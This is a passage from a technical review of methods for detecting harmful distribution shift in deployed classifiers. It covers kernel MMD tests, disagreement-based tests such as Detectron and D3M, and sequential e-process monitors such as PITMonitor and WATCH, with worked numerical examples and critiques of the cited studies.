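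No signal was best for every measure. The shift in mean probabilities best predicted changes in the Brier score and ECE, but it was worse than guessing for AUROC and for F1, a score that balances missed findings against false ones. MMD on representations did not help predict changes in the Brier score, but it had the lowest error for AUROC, narrowly ahead of MMD on the outputs. The team had planned significance tests only for the Brier score. In those tests, the shift in mean logits, the shift in mean probabilities and MMD on probabilities all beat guessing, but neither representation signal did.

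The strong result for mean probabilities is partly due to the Brier score being computed from the same probabilities. The shift in mean probability could not predict the size of the loss in AUROC, because a given shift corresponded to different losses for different kinds of alteration. However, the shift still tended to be larger for alterations that reduced AUROC more, so it could help to rank problems by urgency.

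#### Weak networks and a replication

Before the experiment, Badea and colleagues set a minimum average AUROC of 0.75 on the unaltered images, but their two networks reached only 0.733 and 0.714. The protocol had no rule for what to do if both failed, so the team kept them and limited the study's claims to what the monitors measure. The null-space result would hold for a network of any quality, but the low AUROCs weaken the ranking of signals because a better classifier might lose accuracy in different ways.

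A later, exploratory replication used two other kinds of network, ConvNeXtV2-Atto and MobileViT-XS, whose AUROCs were 0.765 and 0.772. The null-space result was the same, as the representation monitor raised an alarm in all six cases and the logit monitor in none. On the altered images, the representation monitor raised an alarm in 57 of 60 cases and the logit monitor in 36. The shift in mean probabilities was again the best predictor of Brier harm, with a ratio of 0.40. The representation signals also predicted harm better than guessing, with ratios of 0.54 and 0.59, so their failure to do so in the main experiment may not be general.

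The replication also showed that a representation monitor can miss changes that reach the outputs. When the team added constants to the logits, the logit monitor detected the four largest of the six changes, and the representation monitor detected none. This is probably because a change in the representations can be small compared with their overall spread but lie in the directions that affect the outputs. Neither monitor can therefore replace the other, which is one reason Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues combine representations and outputs in a single detector.

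### Size of discrepancy and size of harm

Artificial shifts might mislead us about how well a discrepancy predicts harm. Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, compared artificial and natural shifts using a range of networks trained on ImageNet. They computed several distances between the ImageNet photographs and each shifted set, fitted a line relating each distance to the loss of accuracy on artificially corrupted images, and used these lines to predict accuracy on the other shifted sets.

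Their own method was the difference of confidences, the label-free estimate mentioned earlier, which treats the fall in mean confidence as the fall in accuracy. Suppose a network has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.76 on ordinary photographs, and its mean confidence falls to 0.70 on a new set. Using the new mean confidence as the estimate of accuracy gives 0.70. Subtracting the fall of 0.15 from the known accuracy gives 0.61, which corrects for the network's original overconfidence. The fitted line can also correct for accuracy tending to fall faster than confidence.

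On new kinds of artificial corruption, almost every distance worked well. Assuming no change in accuracy gave an average error of 33 percentage points. The difference of confidences reduced this to 3.9, and so did the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the representations. On natural shifts, such as sketches, artistic renditions and video frames, the results were very different:

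| Method | Average error on natural shifts, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 |
| MMD on representations | 10 |
| Mean confidence | 9.2 |
| Difference in mean entropy | 7.5 |
| Difference of confidences, without a fitted line | 7.2 |
| Difference of confidences, with a fitted line | 5.0 |

MMD more than halved the error of assuming no change, but it was no better than using the mean confidence directly, which requires no fitting. Using the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell the two sets apart was hardly better than assuming no change. The same distance apparently corresponds to different losses of accuracy for blur and for sketches. Engineers who test a monitor only on artificial corruptions could therefore greatly overestimate how well it measures harm.

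The difference of confidences also fails clearly on ImageNet-A, whose collectors chose photographs that a network misclassified. Accuracy was 87 points lower on average, and the method's estimates were off by 39 points. Fitting the line on natural shifts instead reduced the error to 29 points, still far too large for the estimates to be useful. The method works only if confidence falls when accuracy does, and these photographs were chosen so that it would not.

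#### Power relays

MMD can have no relation to harm. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) studied networks that detect faults in a simulated electricity grid from the currents and voltages at one relay. They trained a network at each of eight relays and tested it at the other seven, which gave 56 pairs of training and test relays.

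Averaged over all pairs, F1 was almost the same at the new relays (0.734) as at the original ones (0.730) because two changes offset each other. The false-positive rate, the share of fault-free periods in which the network reported a fault, rose from 8.8% to 34.1%, while the share of faults missed fell from 39.9% to 31.8%. This would be an improvement to an operator who cares about missed faults but a serious failure to one who has to respond to false alarms.

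Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues then compared these error rates with the squared MMD between representations at the two relays. For fault-free periods, the correlation between MMD and the false-positive rate was −0.38, so larger discrepancies went with fewer false positives. For faults, the correlation with the miss rate was 0.35. Rank correlations, which depend less on a few extreme pairs, were only −0.19 and 0.04. A network that wrongly reports faults almost everywhere may give fault-free periods very similar representations, which would make the MMD small when the false-positive rate is high, but the team did not test this explanation.

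The evidence is limited because the correlations come from one training run per relay and the 56 pairs all come from the same eight relays. However, the team used labels to compare faults with faults and fault-free periods with fault-free periods, which a monitor without labels could not do.

The errors also depended on the direction of the shift. Networks trained at the middle of the grid had a false-positive rate of 67% at its two ends, while networks trained at the ends had a rate of 36% at the middle. No distance between the raw measurements could predict this difference, because the distance between two sets of measurements is the same in both directions.

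#### Chest radiographs during COVID-19

In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied a real change over time in 239,235 chest radiographs, taken between 2016 and 2020 in an Ontario hospital system. They monitored the images with an MMD test on windows of 500 images. The test used an autoencoder's representation of the images combined with the outputs of a network that predicts 14 findings.

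The test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay. The change was obvious to radiologists and altered the data, but the network's performance, measured by average AUROC, stayed roughly stable throughout.

This is weaker evidence that the shift was harmless. COVID-19 was not one of the 14 findings, so AUROC could not show whether the network was useful for the new disease. Averages can also hide changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues increased the share of patients from one hospital site in another experiment, average scores changed by less than 3%, but F1 for some findings changed more. Finally, a program extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so a change in how radiologists write could make the labels less accurate.

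How easily the test detected a shift also had little to do with how important the shift was likely to be. With 4,000 images per window, it detected an increase in patients aged 18 to 35 from about 6% to 11%, but it detected an increase in patients over 65 only when their share rose from about 62% to 73%. With 500 images, the test never came close to raising an alarm when the team increased the share of men, even if added male patients made up half the window.

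Kore and colleagues argue that an alarm about the data is useful even when measured performance is stable, because the measurement may be out of date. Suppose a network makes mistakes on 8% of men and 20% of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women, its usual patient mix. The expected error rate is 9.2%. If the mix reverses but the hospital keeps the same monthly sample, the check still gives 9.2%, though the true rate is now 18.8%. A test on the inputs would show that the sample no longer represents the patients.

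### Testing for harm through disagreement

The size of a shift is a poor guide to harm, so some researchers have designed tests meant to respond only to harmful shifts. The leading approach is to check whether other models that fit the reference data equally well would make different predictions on the recent window. If they would, the reference data do not determine the right predictions there.

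Suppose each input is a single number. In the reference data, negative cases lie between 0 and 1 and positive cases between 3 and 4, and the deployed classifier predicts "positive" above a cutoff of 2. Any cutoff between 1 and 3 would fit the reference data perfectly. If all the recent inputs lie between 3 and 4, every such cutoff gives the same predictions, so the test raises no alarm. MMD would detect this shift easily, but the classifier is still right every time. If the recent inputs are instead spread evenly between 1 and 3, a cutoff of 3 would reverse half the deployed classifier's predictions, so the test raises an alarm.

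That alarm still doesn't prove harm, because disagreement shows only that the reference data don't determine the answer. If the true cutoff is 3, the deployed classifier is now wrong half the time, but if the true cutoff is 2, it is still always right.

#### Detectron

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, turned this idea into a test called Detectron. It trains a new classifier to classify the original training data correctly but disagree with the deployed classifier on the recent window. Each disagreement has a weight of 1/(n+1), where n is the number of recent inputs, so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than one more correct prediction on the training data. Detectron then trains up to four more classifiers, each to disagree with the deployed classifier's predictions that the earlier ones matched. The test statistic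 is the share of recent predictions on which at least one of the new classifiers disagrees with the deployed one.

A flexible classifier can learn to contradict some predictions even when nothing has changed. Detectron therefore repeats the procedure on 100 batches of unused reference data and raises an alarm if the share of contradicted predictions in the recent window is above the 95th percentile of the shares in those batches. A second version runs a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction.

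Detectron's main strength is that it works on very small windows. On slides of lymph nodes from a new hospital, it detected the shift in 97% of trials with only 10 images, while the best competing method detected it in 42%. However, all three shifts in the main experiments reduced accuracy, so the results show that Detectron is sensitive to harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones. Its supporting theorem likewise proves that enough extra disagreement implies covariate shift, but not that the shift is harmful.

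#### D3M step by step

Detectron needs the training data and new rounds of training for every window. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* introduces D3M, which avoids both by sampling alternative predictions from a single network:

1. Train the network with a last layer that produces a normal distribution of logits for each input instead of one fixed set. The network's prediction is the class with the highest average probability.
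2. Take a batch of m reference inputs that were not used for training. For each input, draw a set of logits, convert them to probabilities and draw a class label at random from those probabilities. Record the share of the m labels that differ from the network's predictions.
3. Repeat the draws 5,000 times for the same batch and keep the largest share.
4. Do this for 1,000 reference batches and store the 1,000 results.
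5. In deployment, compute the same maximum for the recent window, and raise an alarm if it is at or above the 90th percentile of the stored values (for a false-alarm rate of 10%).

In the hypothetical classifier, a randomly drawn label differs from the prediction 5% of the time for an easy input and 40% of the time for a hard one. In a batch of 50 inputs with the usual mix of easy and hard ones, about 6 labels differ in an average draw, and the most that differ in any of 5,000 draws is about 14. If 80% of the inputs are hard, that maximum rises to about 28, so D3M would raise an alarm.

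The example also shows that D3M in effect monitors the network's confidence in its top class, because the chance that a drawn label differs from the prediction is 1 minus that confidence. This holds exactly unless the method rescales the logits with a temperature, which it did only in the experiment on lymph-node slides. D3M therefore shares the weaknesses of other uncertainty monitors. For example, it would miss the loss of accuracy when the hospital retires the first scanner.

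The table gives detection rates for windows of 10 and 50 inputs:

| Method | False-alarm level | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Lymph-node slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBSD | 5% | 0.13 / 0.46 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.87 |
| Deep kernel MMD | 5% | 0.09 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.05 | 0.42 / 0.69 |
| Detectron, disagreement | 5% | 0.24 / 0.82 | 0.37 / 0.83 | 0.97 / 0.96 |
| Detectron, entropy | 5% | 0.45 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.92 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
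| D3M | 10% | 0.38 / 0.69 | 0.40 / 0.74 | 0.89 / 0.99 |

D3M looks competitive with Detectron. With 200 inputs, it detected at least 99% of the shifts on all three datasets. But the comparison favors D3M. Its false-alarm level was 10%, whereas the other figures match those that Ginsberg and colleagues reported at 5%. The D3M paper also leaves out Detectron's entropy version, which was usually the stronger one. D3M's settings were chosen partly by how well they detected these same shifts, which an engineer who doesn't know the coming shift could not do. The results also count only training runs whose false-alarm rate on reference data was below 10%.

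The best evidence that D3M can ignore a harmless shift comes from hospital records. A network was trained to predict death within 14 days of admission, using records up to mid-2017, and then monitored on each half-year until 2021. Its performance hardly fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm. Several tests based on distances between distributions often flagged the same periods, so the data had clearly changed. When the network was instead trained on patients aged 18 to 52, and patients over 85 were added to the recent data, performance fell, and both D3M and the other methods detected the change. D3M behaved as it should in both cases, but they cover only one harmless shift and one harmful one.

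#### What the guarantee requires

D3M also has a mathematical guarantee for an idealized version that searches every alternative classifier with low error on the reference data. The proofs cover two-class problems and assume that only the inputs change, that the true labels follow a fixed rule, and that this rule is one of the classifiers under consideration.

Under these assumptions, harm implies disagreement, because the true rule is one of the alternatives. If the deployed classifier makes more mistakes than before, it disagrees with the true rule more than before. The argument fails if no classifier under consideration matches the true rule. In the cutoff example, suppose inputs above 3.9 are negative but make up only 1% of the reference data. Every cutoff between 1 and 3 then has an error of 1%. If all the recent inputs are above 3.9, the deployed classifier is always wrong, but every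 alternative agrees with it, so there is no alarm.

Even when the true rule is among the alternatives, the ideal test can miss a harmful shift if the deployed classifier is inaccurate. The test compares the largest disagreement between the classifier and any alternative on the recent window with the largest on the reference data. If the classifier has high error on the reference data, many alternatives are allowed, and some may already disagree with it there as much as any do on the recent window. The paper proves that the detection rate is then only on the order of the false-alarm rate, however large the window, and proposes training a more accurate classifier.

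The reverse step, from disagreement to harm, has no working guarantee. The paper's equivalence lemma assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new inputs is at most κ. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The lemma also requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε bounds the error on the reference data. But the inputs on which two classifiers disagree are one such set, so the probability of disagreement can rise by at most κ, and the condition can never hold for a real shift. The problem is not just in the proof, because in the cutoff example disagreement can rise to 50% while the classifier stays perfectly accurate.

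#### Later approaches

CALD, a monitor that Nguyen and colleagues built for tabular data, uses disagreement differently. It briefly retrains the last part of the network to contradict its original predictions on the recent batch while staying correct on a small labeled set of reference inputs. If the two sets are alike, these goals conflict, and the error on the labeled set stays high. If the recent inputs are very different, the network can meet both goals, so CALD raises an alarm when the error on the labeled set is unusually low.

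Their theorem guarantees this pattern only for extreme shifts, and its condition failed on all ten benchmarks where they checked it. They still found weaker conflict under shift on nine of the ten, so the mechanism seems real even without a proof. Across 14 datasets with shifted inputs, CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods and raised far fewer false alarms on harmless ones. Its signal grew with the harm a shift caused rather than with the size of the shift, except in the tests with label shift and permuted labels described earlier. The comparison with other methods somewhat favors CALD, because the team chose its learning rate using the same known shifts.

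*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* assesses a model's performance more directly, by reproducing the observed shift on older data with known labels and testing the model there. However, the same shift can have different causes. If the average recorded age of patients falls from 60 to 45, the hospital may be treating younger people, or a software fault may be recording a quarter of the ages as zero. To reproduce the first cause, engineers would give more weight to younger patients in the old data. To reproduce the second, they would replace a quarter of the ages with zeros, which could affect accuracy very differently. In experiments on real datasets with simulated faults, distinguishing between these two kinds of cause generally improved estimates of current performance and of how much a repair would help.

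## Monitoring continuously without a flood of false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate keeps that rate only if engineers run it once. If they run it every day on independent data and the distribution doesn't change, the probability of at least one false alarm within 30 days is 1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%. The first false alarm comes after 20 days on average.

Repeated testing still inflates the false alarm rate when each day's data is added to a growing sample. Xu, Liu and Sutherland (2026), in *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing*, give the example of a drug trial that finds no effect with 100 participants and repeats the test a month later with 200. The second test is invalid because the first already had a chance of producing a false positive. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*,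 simulated repeated testing with a statistical bound that fails 10% of the time at any single sample size. When they recomputed the bound as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one failure quickly exceeded 10%.

A Bonferroni correction can restore the false-alarm rate. For 30 daily tests, it lowers the significance level of each to 0.05/30 = 0.0017. If monitoring has no end date, the levels have to keep shrinking so that their sum stays below 0.05. Under one schedule that Podkopaev and Ramdas examined, the level would be about 0.00003 by day 30. They found that such corrections greatly reduce power, partly because they don't account for the overlap between tests on accumulating data.

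### Detection delay and window length

Detection delay is the time between a change and the alarm. It is usually weighed against the average run length, the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. Raising the alarm threshold increases both.

Window length affects the delay differently for large and small shifts. Suppose a clinic screens 100 women a day and the network normally recalls 10% of them. One monitor tests each day's 100 women and raises an alarm at 18 recalls. Another tests 400 women every four days and raises an alarm at 51. Their average run lengths are similar, at about 100 and 91 days. If a change starts at the beginning of a window, the average delays are:

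| New recall rate | One-day windows | Four-day windows |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 20 days | 12 days |
| 15% | 4.2 days | 4.4 days |
| 30% | 1 day | 4 days |

The long window detects small changes sooner than the short window but large ones later, so engineers would have to know the size of the shift in advance to choose the best window. Testing a sliding four-day window every day would detect large changes sooner, but it would also raise more false alarms.

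### Betting against "no change"

An e-process avoids both problems by accumulating evidence that engineers can check at any time. It is the wealth of an imaginary gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the claim that nothing has changed. The gambler chooses each bet before seeing its outcome, and every bet must be fair if the claim is true.

In the screening example, the gambler could bet that the recall rate has risen from 10% to 15%. Each recall multiplies the wealth by 0.15/0.10 = 1.5, and each woman not recalled multiplies it by 0.85/0.90 = 0.944. If the true rate is still 10%, the average factor is 0.10 × 1.5 + 0.90 × 0.944 = 1, so the bet is fair. Suppose the network recalls 14, 17 and 13 of 100 women on three successive days. The wealth is 2.1 after the first day, 18.3 after the second and 24.7 after the third. No single day reaches the 18 recalls that the daily test requires,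 but together the three days provide strong evidence that the rate has risen.

The gambler raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. When nothing has changed, the game is fair and the average wealth never exceeds 1, even if gamblers stop as soon as they reach 20. If more than 5% of gamblers reached 20, their wealth alone would push the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. So the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% however long the monitoring lasts, a result known as Ville's inequality. This limit holds even if the bets are poor, though poor bets delay detection.

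However, this simple gambler loses money while nothing is changing. After 1,000 women at the normal recall rate, the wealth is typically about 0.00002. If the rate then rises to 15%, the wealth takes about 1,100 more women to reach 20, compared with about 250 for a gambler who starts when the rate rises.

One solution is to save some of the original unit for bets that start later. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, in which a new gambler with a full unit joins at every step and the alarm goes off when the gamblers' combined wealth reaches c. This guarantee is weaker because a false alarm will eventually occur, although the average run length before one is at least c observations.

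### PITMonitor for calibration

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents PITMonitor, which applies the first solution to calibration. It uses the probability integral transform (PIT), the probability that the model gave to values at or below the one that occurred. If a model predicts a temperature with a normal distribution of mean 20 and standard deviation 2, and the true temperature is 22, the PIT is 0.84. PITs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when a model is calibrated, and cluster near both ends when it is overconfident. Computing a PIT requires the true outcome, so PITMonitor needs labels.

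The method tests whether the distribution of PITs stays the same, not whether it is even. A model with stable miscalibration therefore causes no more false alarms than a calibrated one, which suits real networks. For each new outcome, PITMonitor does the following:

1. Rank the new PIT among all t values so far and convert its rank R to a p-value, (R − 1 + V)/t, where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.
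2. Bet on the new p-value using a histogram of the earlier ones. With 10 bins, a bin that holds 15% of the histogram's count pays 1.5, and one that holds 5% pays 0.5. The average payoff over the bins is 1, so the bet is fair.
3. Update the wealth as M_t = e_t(M_{t−1} + w_t), where e_t is the payoff and w_t = 1/(t(t+1)).
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 1/α.

The weights w_t divide the original unit among all possible starting times. Half of it enters at the first outcome, a sixth at the second and a twelfth at the third. This is the mixture in Farran's "mixture e-process", and the single update in step 3 avoids the need to track each portion separately. The portion that enters at outcome 2,501 is only about 0.00000016 units, so it alone would have to grow more than 100 million times to trigger an alarm. At a steady exponential growth rate, this takes about six times as long as growing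 from 1 to 20.

After an alarm, PITMonitor estimates when the change happened. For each possible starting point, it compares two explanations of the later p-values, one in which they are spread evenly and one in which their distribution is unknown. It picks the starting point with the strongest evidence against an even spread.

#### Three kinds of drift

Farran tested the method on FriedmanDrift, an artificial stream of data, using a neural network that predicts a number and its uncertainty. Each of 10,000 streams had 2,500 observations before the change and 2,500 after it. The change was either abrupt, gradual over 500 observations, or local, affecting a part of the input space that expanded in stages. The table compares PITMonitor with three detectors from a standard software library, run with their default settings:

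| Detector | Streams with a false alarm | Delay, abrupt | Delay, gradual | Delay, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 27 | 27 | 115 |
| HDDM_A | 6.0% | 60 | 168 | 2,032 |
| KSWIN | 97% | 16 | 172 | 656 |

KSWIN, which repeats a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on a sliding window, shows how badly repeated testing can go wrong. PITMonitor detected the change in 96.2% of streams in all three scenarios and raised an alarm too early in the other 3.8%. HDDM_A detected only 52.5% of the local changes.

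ADWIN, which adjusts its window length automatically, had fewer false alarms and shorter delays than PITMonitor in every scenario. (Surprisingly, ADWIN's delay was the same for abrupt and gradual changes, while every other detector was slower on gradual ones.) But ADWIN limits false alarms only within each window, so they can accumulate on a long stream. PITMonitor's advantages are that its limit on false alarms holds over the whole stream and that it can detect calibration changes that leave the average error unchanged. This benchmark did not test detection of such changes separately.

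PITMonitor was slow on local drift because the early stages barely changed the PITs. Its estimate of when the drift began was off by an average of 1.2 observations for abrupt drift, 6.8 for gradual drift and 1,839 for local drift, where it usually picked the last and strongest stage.

A late change is also hard to detect. New PITs join the pool used for ranking, so the p-values gradually become evenly spread again, while a long stable history makes the histogram slow to adapt. The evidence may fade before the wealth reaches the threshold. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the histogram periodically. Restarting the whole e-process would also help, but each restart would add another 5% chance of a false alarm.

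### Tracking the error rate

PITMonitor can raise an alarm when calibration improves, so engineers have to inspect the PITs to see whether calibration got better or worse. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method instead monitors a chosen measure of loss, such as the error rate or Brier score, and raises an alarm only if it gets worse by more than a stated tolerance.

The method calculates an upper bound on the reference loss and a lower bound on the average loss since deployment. The lower bound is a confidence sequence, so it holds at all times simultaneously with a stated probability. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

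The hypothetical classifier has a reference error rate of 12%, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, an error rate above 17% would count as harmful. The method should not give an alarm when retiring the first scanner raises the error rate to 16%, but it should eventually detect the concept shift that raises it to 28%. Uncertainty about the reference error rate adds a further margin, about 2.5 points in one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 reference labels. With that margin, the method might never detect an error rate of 18%.

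If the average loss never exceeds the reference loss plus the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm stays below a chosen level. This guarantee requires a bounded loss, independent observations and labels that represent the recent inputs. It allows any type of shift, and the distribution can keep changing.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on several kinds of corrupted image, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only shifting the digits horizontally or vertically was consistently harmful, although it was perhaps the mildest corruption to the human eye.

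The method averages over the whole deployment, so a long period of low error can delay an alarm. If the hypothetical classifier has an error rate of 12% on its first 10,000 inputs and 28% afterwards, the average takes about 4,500 more inputs to pass 17%. Starting a new test at every step avoids this delay, but it replaces the lasting guarantee with an average run length of at least 1/δ steps before a false alarm, where δ is the false-alarm level of each test. At δ = 0.05, that guarantees an average of only 20 steps, so δ has to be much smaller. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes another detector for harmful shifts, whose expected delay is shorter when the loss increases more.

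#### Replacing labels with a learned error estimator

*Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that the need for recent labels rules out many early methods. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues therefore train a second model to predict the first model's error on each input. The second model predicted error poorly in their experiments, so they use it only to separate high-error inputs from the rest.

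The method uses labeled reference data to search for a threshold that flags as many high-error inputs as possible while keeping low-error inputs below 20% of those flagged. In deployment, the monitor tracks the share of inputs above this threshold and raises an alarm if that share rises too far.

The guarantee against false alarms assumes that flagged inputs with low error do not become more common. Suppose the threshold flags 10% of reference inputs and a fifth of those have low error, making 2% of all inputs. If the flagged share doubles and the estimator stays equally accurate, that 2% becomes 4% and the assumption fails. This matters little if errors have also doubled, because the alarm is then correct. But a shift can cause false alarms if it produces more inputs that look difficult but that the model handles well.

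Amoukou and colleagues found that the assumption held in only about half of their experiments, though the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. The method also cannot detect a pure concept shift, because it uses only the inputs.

In their largest experiment on natural shifts, they trained income classifiers on 2014 census data from individual US states and applied them to other states and years. The monitor detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. A monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of the harmful shifts. These results come from a more sensitive version of the test, whose guarantee covers only high-error inputs that the estimator flags. The version with the full guarantee had much lower power.

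The method was also compared with Detectron on a medical dataset. With the largest samples, it detected 74% of harmful shifts and 4% of its alarms were false, while Detectron detected 98% but 60% of its alarms were false. However, Detectron raised an alarm on 66% of unshifted batches of 100 inputs, far above its intended 5%. Something in the setup probably violated Detectron's assumptions, so the comparison may exaggerate its false-alarm problem.

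#### Combining a few labels with many predictions

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* combines a few real labels with many synthetic ones from another model. Suppose the synthetic labels give an error rate of 20% on 1,500 unlabeled inputs. On 100 labeled inputs, they give 22%, but the true labels give 26%. The synthetic labels underestimate the error by about 4 points, so the corrected estimate is 24%.

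This estimate is unbiased no matter how bad the synthetic labels are, because the labeled inputs correct for the average error in the synthetic labels. Good synthetic labels reduce the estimate's variance but bad ones can increase it, so the method adjusts how much it relies on them. It uses only past data to make this adjustment, so the guarantee still holds.

The false-alarm guarantee is the same as Podkopaev and Ramdas's and needs no assumption about the labeling model. It requires independent observations and, at every step, true labels for some inputs drawn from the same distribution as the unlabeled ones. Breast screening could not meet the label requirement in real time, because some labels take three years to arrive.

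In the experiments, each step provided 1 labeled and 15 unlabeled inputs. As image noise gradually increased, the loss of a CIFAR-10 classifier passed the tolerated level at step 600. The method raised an alarm at about step 760, while a monitor using only the real labels raised one at step 800. A monitor without labels raised no alarm during the experiment. For a language model answering questions, the loss passed the tolerated level at step 280, and the method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for the monitor using only real labels. These gains are modest, and the experiments allowed a fairly high false-alarm probability of 25%.

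Better labeling models shortened the delay further. In the question-answering task, the alarm came at step 509 on average with a small open model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

### Sequential kernel tests

Betting also works with MMD, and it does not need labels. Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, pair each recent input y with a new reference input x. They use the earlier pairs to estimate the witness function f, the one that best tells the two distributions apart. The wealth is then multiplied by

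1 + λ[f(x) − f(y)],

where λ is the size of the bet and f is scaled so that the difference stays between −1 and 1. If the distributions are the same, the difference averages zero and the bet is fair. With λ = 0.5, a difference of 0.3 multiplies the wealth by 1.15.

The method uses each pair first to test the current witness function and then to improve it, so it needs neither a separate training set nor shuffling. The expected delay is roughly proportional to 1/MMD², as is the window size that an ordinary MMD test needs. Each pair uses up a reference input, so a monitor with a fixed reference window will eventually run out of unused ones.

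Xu and colleagues developed a better way to size the bets. Earlier methods often set λ from the results of all past bets, including early ones based on poor estimates of the witness function. Their method instead sets λ by leaving out each past pair in turn, estimating the witness function from the others, and checking how well that estimate would have predicted the left-out pair. It also keeps bets small while data are scarce.

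On some problems, this raised power by more than five percentage points over other betting rules. The problems tested included distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10.1 using a ResNet-50's features. Every version that estimated the witness function directly did much better than Shekhar and Ramdas's original, which updated it in small steps. However, Xu and colleagues chose the kernel's bandwidth to suit one of the competing betting rules on these same problems, whereas an engineer would have to choose it before seeing the shift.

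### WATCH and adaptation to mild shifts

A monitor that detects every change will raise many alarms for harmless ones. WATCH, the method of Prinster and colleagues, first tries to adapt to a change in the inputs and raises an alarm only if it cannot. It scores how unusual each labeled observation is, for example by the size of the prediction error, and then calculates the share of reference scores that are at least as high. If nothing has changed, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. WATCH uses a betting-based test to detect departures from this even spread.

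A second e-process monitors only the inputs. When it detects a change, WATCH starts applying importance weights to the reference scores. If only the mix of inputs has changed and the weights are right, the shares are evenly spread again. If the main e-process still raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and labels has changed or the new inputs are too different for the weights to work. WATCH diagnoses concept shift when the main e-process raises an alarm but the input monitor does not. This diagnosis can be wrong if the input monitor missed a change.

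On medical spending data with a harmless covariate shift, a standard e-process raised unnecessary alarms and WATCH did not. On CIFAR-10, WATCH adapted when slightly brightened images made up less than half the stream, but it raised an alarm when 70% of the images had the strongest brightness change.

Prinster and colleagues also compared detection delays for concept shifts with those of Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which here tracked how often prediction intervals missed the true value. The table gives the average number of observations before an alarm, first with a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm, then with a minimum average run length:

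| Dataset | WATCH, lasting limit | Podkopaev and Ramdas, lasting limit | WATCH, run length | Podkopaev and Ramdas, run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was more than three times as fast as Podkopaev and Ramdas's method under the lasting limit, but most of this advantage disappeared when both methods could start new tests over time. WATCH checks for changes that it cannot adapt to, whether or not they are harmful, while their method checks for an increase in a chosen loss.

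The false-alarm guarantee for WATCH assumes correct weights, but in practice a classifier estimates them. The first versions of the proof also missed a condition on how later data may depend on earlier data. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample and corrected the theorem. The extra condition holds automatically in their experimental setting, so those results remain valid.

### Correlated data

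Most of these guarantees assume that observations are independent, or at least exchangeable, meaning that every order of the data is equally likely when nothing has changed. Multiple images of the same patient and neighboring video frames usually violate both assumptions.

Suppose a monitor tests the average score of a window with four images per patient, and scores from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average is then 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 times what it would be if the scores were independent. A one-sided test that assumes independence has a false-alarm rate of about 15% instead of 5%. If neighboring video frames have a correlation of 0.95 that decays geometrically with distance, the variance is about 39 times as large and the false-alarm rate is about 40%.

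An e-process has the same problem because correlation makes its bets unfair. In the screening example, suppose the gambler bets on each image instead of each woman. If the network flags one image, it might have an 80% chance of flagging the next image of the same woman. The next bet then multiplies the gambler's money by an average of 0.80 × 1.5 + 0.20 × 0.944 = 1.39, even though nothing has changed.

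Permuting by group is a partial remedy for a test on two windows. The program keeps each patient's images, such as the four images of a mammogram, together in every shuffle. Koch and colleagues' retinal data had about four photographs per patient, so the program would shuffle about a quarter as many units as there are photographs. For video, it can shuffle blocks of frames that are much longer than the time over which frames stay correlated. An e-process can make one bet per patient, using the average score of the patient's images.

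Permuting by group works only if the groups are exchangeable. Patients screened on the same day may share a technician or a machine setting, in which case the day is the right group. A month of data then has only about 30 groups, and a test that needs at least four groups per side cannot compare two three-day windows. A patient with images in both windows also links the two sides, so engineers may have to keep only one visit per patient. Grouping also does not remove seasonal patterns or slow trends.

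*Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024) suggests another remedy for sequential tests, which is to use only every nth sample, with n large enough that the correlation between the samples used is low. This discards little information when neighboring frames are almost identical, but it can delay detection when they are not.

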